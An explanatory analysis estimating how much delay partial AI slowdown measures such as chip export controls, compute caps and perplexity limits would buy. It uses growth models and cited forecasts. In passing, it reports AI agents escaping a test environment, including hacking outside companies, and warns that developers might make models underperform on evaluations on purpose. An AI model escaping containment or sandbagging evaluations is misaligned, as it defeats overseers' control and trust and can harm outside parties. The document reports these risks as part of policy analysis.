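# Estimating how many months of delay partial AI slowdown measures buy

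## Partial AI slowdown measures and the inputs they restrict

A partial slowdown measure restricts some AI developers, or some of the inputs they need, while AI development continues elsewhere. Chip controls have the longest record, as the United States has controlled exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Newer proposals would limit how much computing power or which AI models a company may use for research. A worldwide halt would need at least the United States and China to agree. If they do not, the practical question is how many months a lesser measure would delay a given capability.

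Most existing estimates of how long these measures would delay AI development are judgments. In *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026, forecasters at the nonprofit AI Futures Project guess that US regulation alone could add at most about a year of delay, while an international agreement could add years and perhaps decades. The one-year figure depends on another guess, about how long China would need to catch up if American companies stopped. Checking such estimates requires knowing what goes into a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), because each measure affects a particular input or step in development.

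### How a frontier model is made

The first input is chips, which developers install by the tens of thousands in data centers or rent from companies that do. Compute is the processing capacity of these chips, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP) or in equivalents of a familiar chip, usually Nvidia's H100. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, reports that the largest known data center holds the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s and that a gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build. A developer that loses access to chips on that scale cannot quickly build a replacement.

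The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages of developing a model on this hardware. Staff first collect and clean the training data. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts its weights, the strengths of its internal connections, to reduce its mistakes. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. Developers alternate between refining and testing until the model meets their specification, then add filters, tools and an interface to make a product.

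Release comes last, and a company can use a finished model internally long before any customer sees it. Inference, which means running a trained model for customers or inside the company, also uses compute. It uses more than it once did because recent "reasoning" models work through intermediate steps before they answer.

This sequence leaves out most spending on research compute. Before a company commits to a large training run, its researchers try ideas on smaller ones, generate artificial data and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the final runs behind released models accounted for 9.6% of research and development (R&D) compute spending at OpenAI, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax. These dollar shares depend on assumptions about chip prices and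 how heavily the chips were used. The final runs were a minority of spending at all three companies despite very different budgets. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, while the two Chinese companies spent $141 million and $216 million over comparable periods.

R&D compute covers experiments, training runs and any AI agents that do research, but not the compute a company uses to serve customers. Epoch AI infers from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference for its customers, a split of roughly 60% to 40%.

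Researchers are needed at every stage to choose the experiments, write the code and interpret the results, and what they learn spreads more easily than chips do. Denain and Wu point out that a company behind the frontier can skip much of the search once it knows what worked for the leaders. One shortcut is distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic has disclosed that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from its model Claude. MiniMax's larger share for final runs fits the idea that followers need less experimentation, but Z.ai's share does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

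### Software efficiency and effective compute

Much of what researchers produce is software efficiency, meaning more capability per unit of compute. Better training algorithms and better data both raise it. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines effective compute as the efficiency gain multiplied by the compute used in training. This equals the compute a developer would have needed to build the same model with the old methods. Forecasters use effective compute as a stand-in for capability. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that GPT-4 had 100,000 to a million times the effective training compute of GPT-2, which came out about four years earlier.

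Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 units of compute this year. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so suppose the developer has 500 units next year and its methods are three times as efficient. The new model then has an effective compute of 500 × 3 = 1,500 of this year's units. If a rule holds the developer at 100 units, effective compute still rises to 300, because the rule doesn't restrict improvements in methods.

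Nobody knows well how large the second factor is. A common figure is three a year, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses to calculate that a model needing 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need only about 1,000 two years later. Epoch AI's best guess is nearer ten, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, and the researcher who made it concedes that it might be different on another day. At ten, the developer in the example goes from 100 to 1,000 on the same chips. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated the factor directly, by finding later models that matched earlier ones on less compute. The median was also about ten, but individual estimates ranged from 2 to 400, and the researchers call the method quite unreliable. They also note that OpenAI's GPT-5 performed about as well as xAI's Grok 4 with around a fifth of the training compute. The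 two models came out about a month apart, so the comparison is better evidence of how much two developers' software can differ at one time than of yearly progress.

The two factors in the example are probably not independent. Researchers find efficiency gains by running experiments, so a rule that reduces the chips available for experiments also slows software progress. Some gains also grow with the size of the training run. In one set of tests that Epoch AI discusses, the transformer (the design behind today's language models) beat an older design by a factor of 6.3 at one scale and by 26 at a scale thirty times larger. If much of software progress is of this kind, a limit on compute reduces the software factor of three as well as the compute factor of five. If more of it comes from better data, which Epoch AI also finds plausible, software could keep improving with a fixed stock of chips.

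### The measures

Governments tend to target compute because it is physical. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that outsiders can detect large clusters, sellers can exclude buyers, regulators can measure processing power, and a few firms dominate the supply chain. Data and algorithms are much easier to copy and share. Four of the six measures below therefore apply to chips or to how developers use them.

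| Measure | Input it restricts | Whom it binds | Whom or what it leaves free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Chips that a country's firms can buy | Sellers of controlled chips; buyers in China and firms headquartered there | US developers; chips that China makes itself |
| Limits on remote chip access | Chips that a firm can rent abroad | Suppliers and operators of data centers that serve Chinese firms above a threshold | Rentals below the threshold; most customers headquartered elsewhere |
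| Caps on training runs | Compute in a single run | Developers who train on monitored clusters | Small unmonitored clusters; runs below the cap |
| Minimum shares of compute for customers or safety research | Compute for research on capabilities | Frontier companies in the regulating country | Foreign developers; other owners of AI chips |
| Limits on which models may do AI research | AI research labor | Frontier companies in the regulating country | Human researchers; foreign developers |
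| Pre-release review | Date of release | Developers who offer a model to outsiders | Training and internal use, unless the rule covers them |

Export controls change often, so any estimate of their effect needs a date. In January 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) loosened them. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for sales to China of chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States. BIS still presumes denial for more powerful chips.

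Chinese firms could get around a ban on buying chips by renting them in third countries. In November the bureau issued a rule that it presented as a way to stop this (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers need a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to firms headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. That equals about 570 chips at the January rule's threshold of 21,000 units per chip. Pre-training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, so the rule also restricts access to much less computing power than frontier training requires. Data centers that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a license.

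Regulators would have to keep lowering a cap on training runs as software efficiency improves. Suppose they set the cap at the compute that a dangerous model needs today. If efficiency triples every year, a developer can train the same model with a ninth of that compute two years later. If efficiency grows sixtyfold every year, the top of the range in *The Closing Window* (2026), the developer would need less than a three-thousandth. Eventually, the cap would have to cover clusters too small for regulators to find. It would also leave most exploratory work unrestricted. At OpenAI in 2024, about nine-tenths of R&D compute spending went to something other than the final training runs of released models.

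The AI Futures Project targets that larger part. It suggests that frontier companies spend at least 70% of their compute on inference for outside customers and at least 25% on safety research, which leaves at most 5% for improving capabilities. Companies would have to publish the code and results of their safety work, with limited exceptions. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, but publication would discourage cheating, because a company that used its safety share to strengthen its models would fund the work alone and give the benefits to its competitors. Auditors inside each company would check the allocation. Companies would also have to stop training on customer data and buying AI-generated data, since either could let them use the customer share for research.

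For a company with Anthropic's 2025 split, this would cut capabilities research from at most 60% of compute to 5%, a reduction of up to twelvefold. Progress would slow by a smaller factor. In its median case, *How slower does takeoff go with 10x less compute* estimates that a tenfold cut in R&D compute would slow progress about sixfold, though this figure comes from a model rather than from measurement.

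Another of the AI Futures Project's options restricts AI labor instead of chips. Only models that finished training at least nine months earlier could conduct or assist AI research. A company could train a stronger model and sell it, but could not use it to help build the next one until nine months after its training ended. Auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research, and the AI Futures Project expects that to take some iteration.

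In a pre-release review, an agency or outside evaluator examines a finished model before the developer can release it to customers. The developer can keep using its chips during the review and, unless the review also covers internal use, can use the new model to help develop its successor. Delaying the public release by a month may therefore not delay the next model at all.

Rules that bind only the leading companies also miss much of the world's AI hardware. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's share of the world's working AI compute at 10% to 15% at the end of 2025, and the top developers' combined share at probably under half. The owners of the rest could still train models themselves or rent their chips to someone else for training.

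### The milestones that models count between

An estimate in months needs a start and an end. Several models of AI research use two milestones for these, which *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) defines. The first is the Automated Coder, an AI that can do all of an AI project's coding and so replace its entire coding staff. The second is top-expert-dominating AI, which matches or beats the best human specialists in almost every kind of mental work. The time between the two is the takeoff period. During this period, AI becomes able to do all of AI research, including choosing experiments, after which human researchers are no longer an important input.

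The AI Futures Project uses a full-speed takeoff of 1.5 years as an example. Its team members' median dates for the Automated Coder range from 2027 to 2030. The model behind such figures uses some data, but its makers describe many of its settings as intuitive guesses, and they adjust the output by hand. One forecaster's settings gave a 43% chance that getting from the Automated Coder to superintelligence takes under three years, and he raised this to 60% based on his judgment. Superintelligence is a later milestone than top-expert-dominating AI, so "takeoff" lengths from two sources may cover different periods.

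### Who wants the number

Advocates of pacing want an estimate of the delay because they have to decide whether acting without other countries is worthwhile. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that these employees had asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, should that become necessary. The same month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that developers may have to pace AI so that society can "harden around some of these new capability levels", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's own agents had just escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. The AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). If domestic rules delay AI by a year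 at most, they fall far short of that goal on their own, and the case for them depends on what people do with the year or on whether other countries follow.

Export-control planners need a different figure, the gap between American and Chinese developers, because BIS justifies its rules by the need to maintain American technological superiority. A measure that delayed both groups by six months would do nothing for that goal.

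Skeptics think partial slowdowns gain too few months or do too much harm to be worthwhile. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, favors restraint but takes these objections seriously. A developer that slows down alone gains only as much time as its lead over competitors, which may be small in a close race. Slowing down also delays the benefits of safe AI for people alive now. It can help authoritarian governments catch up or pull ahead, and it can create an overhang, a stock of unused capacity for fast progress that developers draw on once the restriction ends. Carlsmith answers that safety work takes time even when AIs do most of it, so in scenarios where survival requires slowing down, refusing to do so would be fatal.

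## What a month of delay measures

A claim that a measure "buys six months" is ambiguous unless it specifies what is delayed and for whom. The most direct quantity is milestone delay, which is the date a developer reaches a capability with the measure in force minus the date it would have reached it otherwise. The slowdown factor is the time between two milestones under the measure divided by the time it would have taken without it. If a developer would have taken 18 months to get from one milestone to the next and takes 36 under the measure, the factor is 2. Capability lag compares two developers, and is the number of months since the leader first had the capability that the follower has now.

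These can yield very different results for the same measure. Suppose developer A would reach the Automated Coder in January 2029 and top-expert-dominating AI in July 2030, an 18-month takeoff. Developer B would reach both milestones six months after A, and we assume for now that B's progress does not depend on A's.

| Measure | A's delay to the Automated Coder | A's delay to top-expert-dominating AI | A's slowdown factor between them | B's lag on reaching the Automated Coder |
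|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 months |
| Six-month pause for A in 2028 | 6 months | 6 months | 1 | 0 |
| Half speed for A after the Automated Coder | 0 | 18 months | 2 | 6 months |
| Chip controls that set B back six months | 0 | 0 | 1 | 12 months |

The pause delays the milestone by six months, but it has no effect as measured by the slowdown factor, and it eliminates A's lead as measured by capability lag. The chip controls leave the frontier unchanged but double B's lag, which is what American export-control planners want.

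### Shifting and stretching

The pause in the table shifts every later date on A's path by the same six months, while running at half speed stretches the path, putting more time between milestones. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, Calero argues that we should judge a slowdown by how much time it adds in a "critical window", the range of capabilities where preparation does the most good. For alignment, this might be the stage when models are close enough to dangerous that researchers can study the real problem and get help from the models.

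Calero's example is the six-month pause on training models more capable than GPT-4, which the Future of Life Institute proposed in an open letter after GPT-4 came out. Suppose the window would have run from January 2029 to January 2030 without a pause. A six-month pause in 2027 would move it to July 2029 through July 2030, and researchers would still have twelve months. They might have slightly fewer if an overhang built up during the pause and progress rebounded afterwards.

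A slowly rising training cap would lengthen the window if it started before the window opened and stayed in force until the window closed. At half speed, a 12-month window would last 24 months. But nobody knows where the window is, and people may not recognize it even while they are in it. Calero therefore prefers limits that regulators can tighten or loosen as evidence comes in, but accepts that a full pause could be right if dangerous capabilities arrive suddenly or without warning signs. But a longer window also gives thieves more time to steal a model's weights.

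Proposed slowdown measures delay different stages of AI development. In the AI Futures Project's modeling, limiting capabilities research to a small, constant share of compute adds most of its delay at relatively low capability levels. The rule that only models at least nine months old may do AI research allows faster progress early on and slower progress later. Starting either restriction sooner mostly delays the Automated Coder and adds less time to the takeoff. Two rules could therefore delay top-expert-dominating AI by the same amount but leave very different amounts of time for the takeoff. This difference matters if late months are worth more to alignment research than early ones, but it matters less for work such as passing a law, which takes about as long whatever the models can do.

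### One developer's delay and the world's

Now suppose that a regulation delays A's Automated Coder by 12 months, from January 2029 to January 2030. The regulation doesn't cover B, which still gets there in July 2029. The first Automated Coder therefore arrives six months later than it would have, and the other six months of A's delay put A behind B.

As long as B keeps to its schedule, the world's delay is the smaller of A's delay and A's lead. The same limit applies to the half-speed rule in the table. It delays A by 18 months at the second milestone, but B reaches that milestone in January 2031, so the world is delayed by only six months. Chip controls that affect only B do not delay the world.

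A trailing developer's schedule may well depend on the leader's. The AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese developers are 4 to 8 months behind American ones. It guesses that they would need about a year to catch up if the Americans stopped, because they distill American models and reuse American algorithms. If that is right, a long American halt would delay AI progress worldwide by about a year.

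Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that, according to OpenAI, one of its agents broke out of an isolated training environment, and the company responded in September by halting work on its strongest models for a time, "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI now argues for shared rules so that cautious developers don't fall behind. OpenAI's competitive loss is poor evidence that the halt delayed AI development worldwide. If a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities, the worldwide delay was close to zero.

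### What would have happened anyway

Every delay is the difference between a date people can observe and one they can't. Say forecasters expect A to reach a milestone in January 2029. The government then caps A's R&D compute, a chip shortage begins, and A reaches the milestone in October, nine months late. If the shortage alone would have delayed A until July, the cap added three months. If the shortage left A with fewer chips than the cap allowed, the cap added nothing. Long waits for new data centers or a fall in investment could have the same effect, and Calero notes that the AI industry is already short of compute.

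There may also be no single correct way to divide the nine months. For example, the cap alone might have delayed A by eight months and the shortage alone by six. The cap would then add eight months of delay in a world with plenty of chips, but three in A's actual world, where chips were short. Anyone estimating the cap's effect has to specify which of these worlds they mean.

OpenAI's history shows how easily an evaluator could go wrong. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the AI evaluation organization METR, analyzes log-perplexity figures that OpenAI had published for 13 of its models. Log-perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

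In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a pseudonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong, suggests a mundane explanation, which is that OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. gw offers this as the hypothesis to beat but doesn't claim that it is definitely true. If the US government had capped training runs in 2023, the flat years would have looked like proof that the cap worked, and the jump in 2026 would have looked like a rebound after developers found a way around it.

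A before-and-after comparison can also miss a real slowdown. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. If a measure had started that month and cut the new rate by a quarter, progress would still have been about 1.4 times as fast as before (1.9 × 0.75), and the measure would have appeared to speed AI up. Comparing restricted developers with unrestricted ones avoids this problem only if the restriction doesn't affect the unrestricted group, so the comparison works poorly when developers copy one another's methods.

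### Expected delay

If a government has not yet adopted a measure, an estimate of the delay also has to include the chance that the government will never adopt it or will enforce it badly. The numbers below are invented.

| Outcome | Chance | Delay | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government does not adopt the measure | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| Adopts it but enforces it poorly | 24% | 2 months | 0.5 months |
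| Adopts it and enforces it well | 12% | 12 months | 1.4 months |
| Adopts it and other countries follow | 4% | 60 months | 2.4 months |

The mean delay is about 4.3 months, and more than half of it comes from the 4% case. The median is zero because no delay is by far the most likely outcome. Real estimates may well be similarly skewed, since an international agreement could add far more delay than American rules alone. If an estimate gives domestic rules even a small chance of leading to such an agreement, that chance will contribute much of the mean.

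The right figure depends on who will use it. A legislator deciding whether to adopt the measure can ignore the 60% chance that it isn't adopted, and use the delay expected if it is, which has a mean of about 11 months and a median of 2. A campaigner who could raise the chance of adoption from 40% to 45% would add 5% of those 11 months, or a little over two weeks, to the expected delay. If there is any chance that the measure prevents the milestone forever, the mean becomes infinite and stops being useful. Forecasters can then report the median, or count delay only up to a fixed date.

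### Choosing a yardstick

Dating a milestone requires a measure of capability. One such measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes successfully half the time, where length is how long the task takes human professionals. Another is a benchmark score, but Epoch AI finds that models tend to max out individual benchmarks within one to three years. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks. It assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty so that the gap between the two predicts the model's score.

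The size of an ECI point depends on the curve that Epoch AI assumes between a model's capability and its benchmark scores, so going from 130 to 140 may not be the same improvement as going from 140 to 150. This mostly doesn't affect delay estimates, because stretching the scale doesn't change the date when a developer reaches the capability now scored 150, or the time it took to get there from the capability now scored 140. It does affect a statement that a measure cut progress "from 14 points a year to 7", because both rates depend on how the scale is stretched.

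Converting a gap in points into months is also risky because it requires assuming a trend. Epoch AI reports that the frontier has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 a year for models without reasoning. Using a related METR graph of Anthropic's models, *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) converts gaps of 1.6 to 1.7 points between internal and public models into three weeks of progress, based on a trend of 29 points a year. If the trend were half as steep, the same gaps would equal six weeks. Outsiders cannot easily check the trend because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

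Measures of AI progress disagree even about the past. Epoch AI estimates a 90% speed-up in April 2024 on the ECI, while on METR's time horizon the speed-up is 40% and comes in October 2024. If measures of a large acceleration differ by that much, a 20% slowdown would be hard to detect. The problem may be getting worse, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Regulation would also give companies a reason to cheat. The AI Futures Project suggests that regulators use something like the ECI, but warns that companies might make their models underperform on purpose. It thinks auditors could probably catch this by fine-tuning the models on AI research tasks and having AI auditors review the company's research.

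In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed a different yardstick, based on how well a language model predicts text. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Log-perplexity, also called loss, is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and perplexity is the exponential of that average. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2 and, with natural logarithms, a loss of about 0.69. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued for using this measure to compare developers and set shared safety standards. He wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they will not cross until they can understand and monitor AI behavior better. Sam Altman and OpenAI's president,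 Greg Brockman, backed the idea a week later. As Constantin points out, they did not say where the first limit should be or who would check it.

Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that perplexity has kept working as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. But it describes a model after pre-training only. In December, Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing the company's loss figures and describing the drawbacks of using loss as a limit. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later training stage that rewards models for good answers. As Lorica summarizes Anthropic's argument, a limit on pre-training would give developers a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. They could also use the waiting time to find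 better training methods.

Loss can fail to reflect large differences in capability. Lorica notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. If those are ECI points, the difference is about 19 months of progress at 14 points a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A regulator watching only perplexity would have missed the arrival of reasoning models. Lags in months also become erratic when they are calculated from perplexity. A follower whose log-perplexity is 0.05 worse than OpenAI's would be more than two years behind at the company's old rate of improvement and about four months behind at its new one.

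Developers might also find ways to make their perplexity artificially high. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, points out that a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Scores can also differ by accident. Two models might both give the correct next word a probability of 1/16. If one treats the word as a single token, its perplexity is 16. If the other splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) warns that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a naive comparison would put Anthropic's models much closer to any limit. Regulators could correct for differences in tokenization, as Ivanov did when comparing models.

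That comparison covered 19 reasoning models whose weights are public. Among models with equal perplexity, ECI scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, 52% of the 13.3 points a year at the open-weight frontier. If the same holds for the leading companies, a perplexity cap would slow progress by a factor of at most about 1.9, so a step that now takes a year would take about 23 months. The 95% interval for the share is 35% to 75%, which corresponds to 16 to 34 months for that step. Ivanov is unsure that the result carries over, especially once a cap makes later training the only way to improve. Companies would then put far more effort into later training than they did in the period he measured, and the cap would probably delay progress less.

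## From slower compute growth to later capability milestones

Most partial measures reduce compute, so estimating what they buy requires a way to turn lost compute into lost months. The simplest way assumes that effective compute grows by the same factor, G, every year. Suppose a measure cuts effective compute once, to 1/k of its previous path, and leaves the growth rate alone. The developer then reaches any given level late, by the time it takes effective compute to grow k-fold. Since effective compute grows G^t-fold in t years, that time is the t for which G^t = k:

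delay in years = ln k / ln G

If training compute grows fourfold a year and software efficiency 3.5-fold, G is 4 × 3.5 = 14. Halving compute then delays a capability milestone by ln 2 / ln 14 = 0.26 years, or about 3 months, and a tenfold cut delays it by about 10.5 months. Because the delay grows with the logarithm of the cut, a hundredfold cut causes only twice the delay of a tenfold one, or about 21 months.

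G depends on the rate of software progress, which is uncertain. The table holds compute growth at fourfold and covers four values for software progress: 3.5, Epoch AI's best guess (about 10), and the two ends of Epoch AI's interval (2 and 50).

| Yearly growth in software efficiency | G | Delay from halving compute | Delay from a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 8 | 4.0 months | 13.3 months |
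| 3.5-fold | 14 | 3.2 months | 10.5 months |
| 10-fold | 40 | 2.3 months | 7.5 months |
| 50-fold | 200 | 1.6 months | 5.2 months |

The faster AI progresses, the less a given cut in compute growth delays capability milestones. But the delay is less uncertain than the rate of software progress, since a 25-fold range in that rate changes the delay by a factor of only about 2.5.

### One-off cuts and slower growth

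A one-off cut delays every milestone by the same number of months, while slower growth delays distant milestones more than near ones. At G = 14, a 1,000-fold gain in effective compute takes ln 1,000 / ln 14 = 2.6 years, and at half the exponential rate it takes 5.2 years. In general, if growth runs at a fraction f of its old exponential rate, a milestone that was T years away takes T / f years, so the delay is T × (1/f − 1), which equals T at half speed.

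| Gain in effective compute needed | Time without a measure | Delay from a tenfold cut | Delay from half the growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 5 months | 10.5 months | 5 months |
| 10-fold | 10.5 months | 10.5 months | 10.5 months |
| 1,000-fold | 2.6 years | 10.5 months | 2.6 years |
| 1,000,000-fold | 5.2 years | 10.5 months | 5.2 years |

Halving the exponential rate means halving ln G, which lowers the annual growth factor G from 14 to √14, or about 3.7. Halving G itself, from 14 to 7, is a smaller slowdown. The 1,000-fold gain then takes about 3.5 years, a delay of 11 months.

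The same policy can cause very different delays, depending on how much software progress needs growing compute. Suppose a measure halves the exponential growth rate of compute, from fourfold to twofold a year. If software efficiency keeps improving 3.5-fold a year, G falls to 7 and the 1,000-fold gain is delayed by 11 months. If software progress slows in proportion, G falls to 3.7 and the delay is 31 months.

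### Adding up several measures

Delays from one-off cuts add when the measures reduce different factors of the same product. Suppose one rule halves the number of chips a developer has, and another halves the share of those chips it uses for R&D. Its R&D compute falls to a quarter. By the simple conversion, the delay is ln 4 / ln 14 years, or 6.3 months, which is the sum of the delays each rule would cause alone.

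The delays from two caps on the same quantity don't add. If one rule limits a training run to half the compute that the developer would have used and another limits it to a tenth, only the tighter cap binds, so the total delay is 10.5 months rather than the 13.6 months found by adding the two delays. A limit in absolute FLOP may likewise add no delay beyond that from a chip shortage, but a limit set as a share of compute still adds delay.

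Slowing both compute and software growth can cause a longer delay than the two separate delays added together. Halving the exponential growth rate of compute alone delays a 1,000-fold gain by 11 months, and halving that of software alone delays it by 10. Halving both delays it by 31 months, because each slowdown lengthens the period during which the other applies.

### METR's time horizon

Milestones should describe what an AI can do, and effective compute is only a proxy for that. The best-developed attempt to connect effective compute to capability uses METR's time horizon.

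For *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR has skilled professionals attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An AI agent then makes six attempts at each task. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human completion time. The 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the predicted chance is 50%. The 80% horizon is defined the same way and is shorter.

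The two hours in a two-hour horizon is how long the tasks take people, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% for every two-hour task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Unlike most real work, the tasks come with full instructions and results that a program can score. METR compares the people it times to new hires who have never seen the project.

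METR (2026) estimates that the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Compute grew exponentially over the same years.

### Why compute might set the pace

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, asked what would happen to the horizon if compute growth slowed. Their model has two equations. In the first, the time horizon Y depends only on effective compute, which is software efficiency A times training compute C:

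Y = F(A × C)

The second equation describes research. Software efficiency grows faster when developers have more compute for experiments, E, and more slowly as efficiency rises, because good ideas become harder to find:

growth rate of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

Here λ is how much extra experiments help, and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. The equation does not include researchers.

The first equation sets the horizon's growth rate equal to an elasticity times the sum of the growth rates of training compute and software efficiency. This elasticity is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%. The second equation implies that software can improve at a steady rate only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so its growth rate settles at λ/β times that of experimental compute. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that training and experiments each take a constant share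 of R&D compute, so both grow at the same rate as R&D compute. The horizon's growth rate is then the elasticity × (1 + λ/β) × the growth rate of R&D compute.

Horizon and compute both grew at roughly constant rates through 2025, which is possible in this model only if the elasticity was constant too. If it stays constant, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to compute's, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves that of the horizon.

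Whitfill and colleagues estimate the elasticity at about 0.454 and take a value of about 0.95 for λ/β from earlier work. If compute grows fourfold a year, its logarithmic growth rate is 1.39. Software then grows at a rate of 0.95 × 1.39 = 1.32, or 3.7-fold a year, and the horizon grows at 0.454 × (1.39 + 1.32) = 1.23. At that rate the horizon doubles every 6.8 months, close to the doubling time METR measured. If compute grew only twofold a year, the horizon would double every 13.5 months.

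The two equations also change the estimated delay from a one-off cut. The earlier estimate of 10.5 months for a tenfold cut was based on software improving as before. If the cut applies to all R&D compute, experiments shrink as well, and software gradually falls behind its old path. In the long run, the delay equals the time compute takes to grow back to its previous level. At fourfold annual growth, compute takes ln 10 / ln 4 = 1.7 years to grow tenfold, so the delay approaches 20 months. Halving R&D compute eventually causes a delay of 6 months instead of 3. A cap on individual training runs would cause delays closer to the lower figures, because final runs use a minority of R&D compute and most experiments could continue.

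### The test on Llama and Qwen

If the elasticity is constant, the logarithm of the horizon should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute among models that share the same algorithms and differ only in compute, and the slope should be the same for every model family. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each of which comes in several sizes. They ran METR's tasks on the Llama models, less carefully than METR usually does, and otherwise inferred horizons from benchmark scores.

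They gave each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level, and a single shared slope explained most of the remaining variation in the 30 data points (R² = 0.906). The line flattened somewhat at the top. This may be because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same data, so the ratio of data to model size differed between sizes, and so did training efficiency. Adjusting for this raised R² to 0.949.

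This supports the first equation over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but the evidence comes from only two families, and Whitfill and colleagues do not consider it decisive. It doesn't test the second equation, in which software progress depends on experimental compute. The second equation matters more for policy because it accounts for the difference between 11 and 31 months in the earlier example.

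The flattening may also be real. When Whitfill and colleagues let the elasticity decline as compute grows, the fit improved slightly, to 0.972, and the predicted delays became much longer.

### The forecast

To produce dates, Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's past R&D compute from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data. For future compute, they used OpenAI's spending projections through 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. In these projections, compute stays near its old trend until about 2028, then grows more slowly.

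In the forecast, AI completes one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. The delay is seven years for one-month tasks at 80% reliability. For one-week tasks at 50%, it is about two years, or seven if the elasticity declines. Harder milestones are delayed longer because, as with the growth cuts above, more of the progress toward them happens in the slow period.

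The slowdown in this forecast comes from investment, not regulation, but it affects how much delay regulation would add. A cap that held OpenAI to the slower path would add none, but a one-off cut in compute would cause a longer delay when compute is growing more slowly. With the exponential rate halved, G is 3.7, and a tenfold cut causes a delay of 21 months by the simple conversion, twice as long as before.

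### Labor, software and the compute projection

The second equation leaves out researchers, which is a strong simplification. To check how much this matters, Whitfill and colleagues add labor, give it about two-thirds of the weight in research, and assume that it grows 1.6-fold a year, as OpenAI's staff has. Halving compute growth then slows the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

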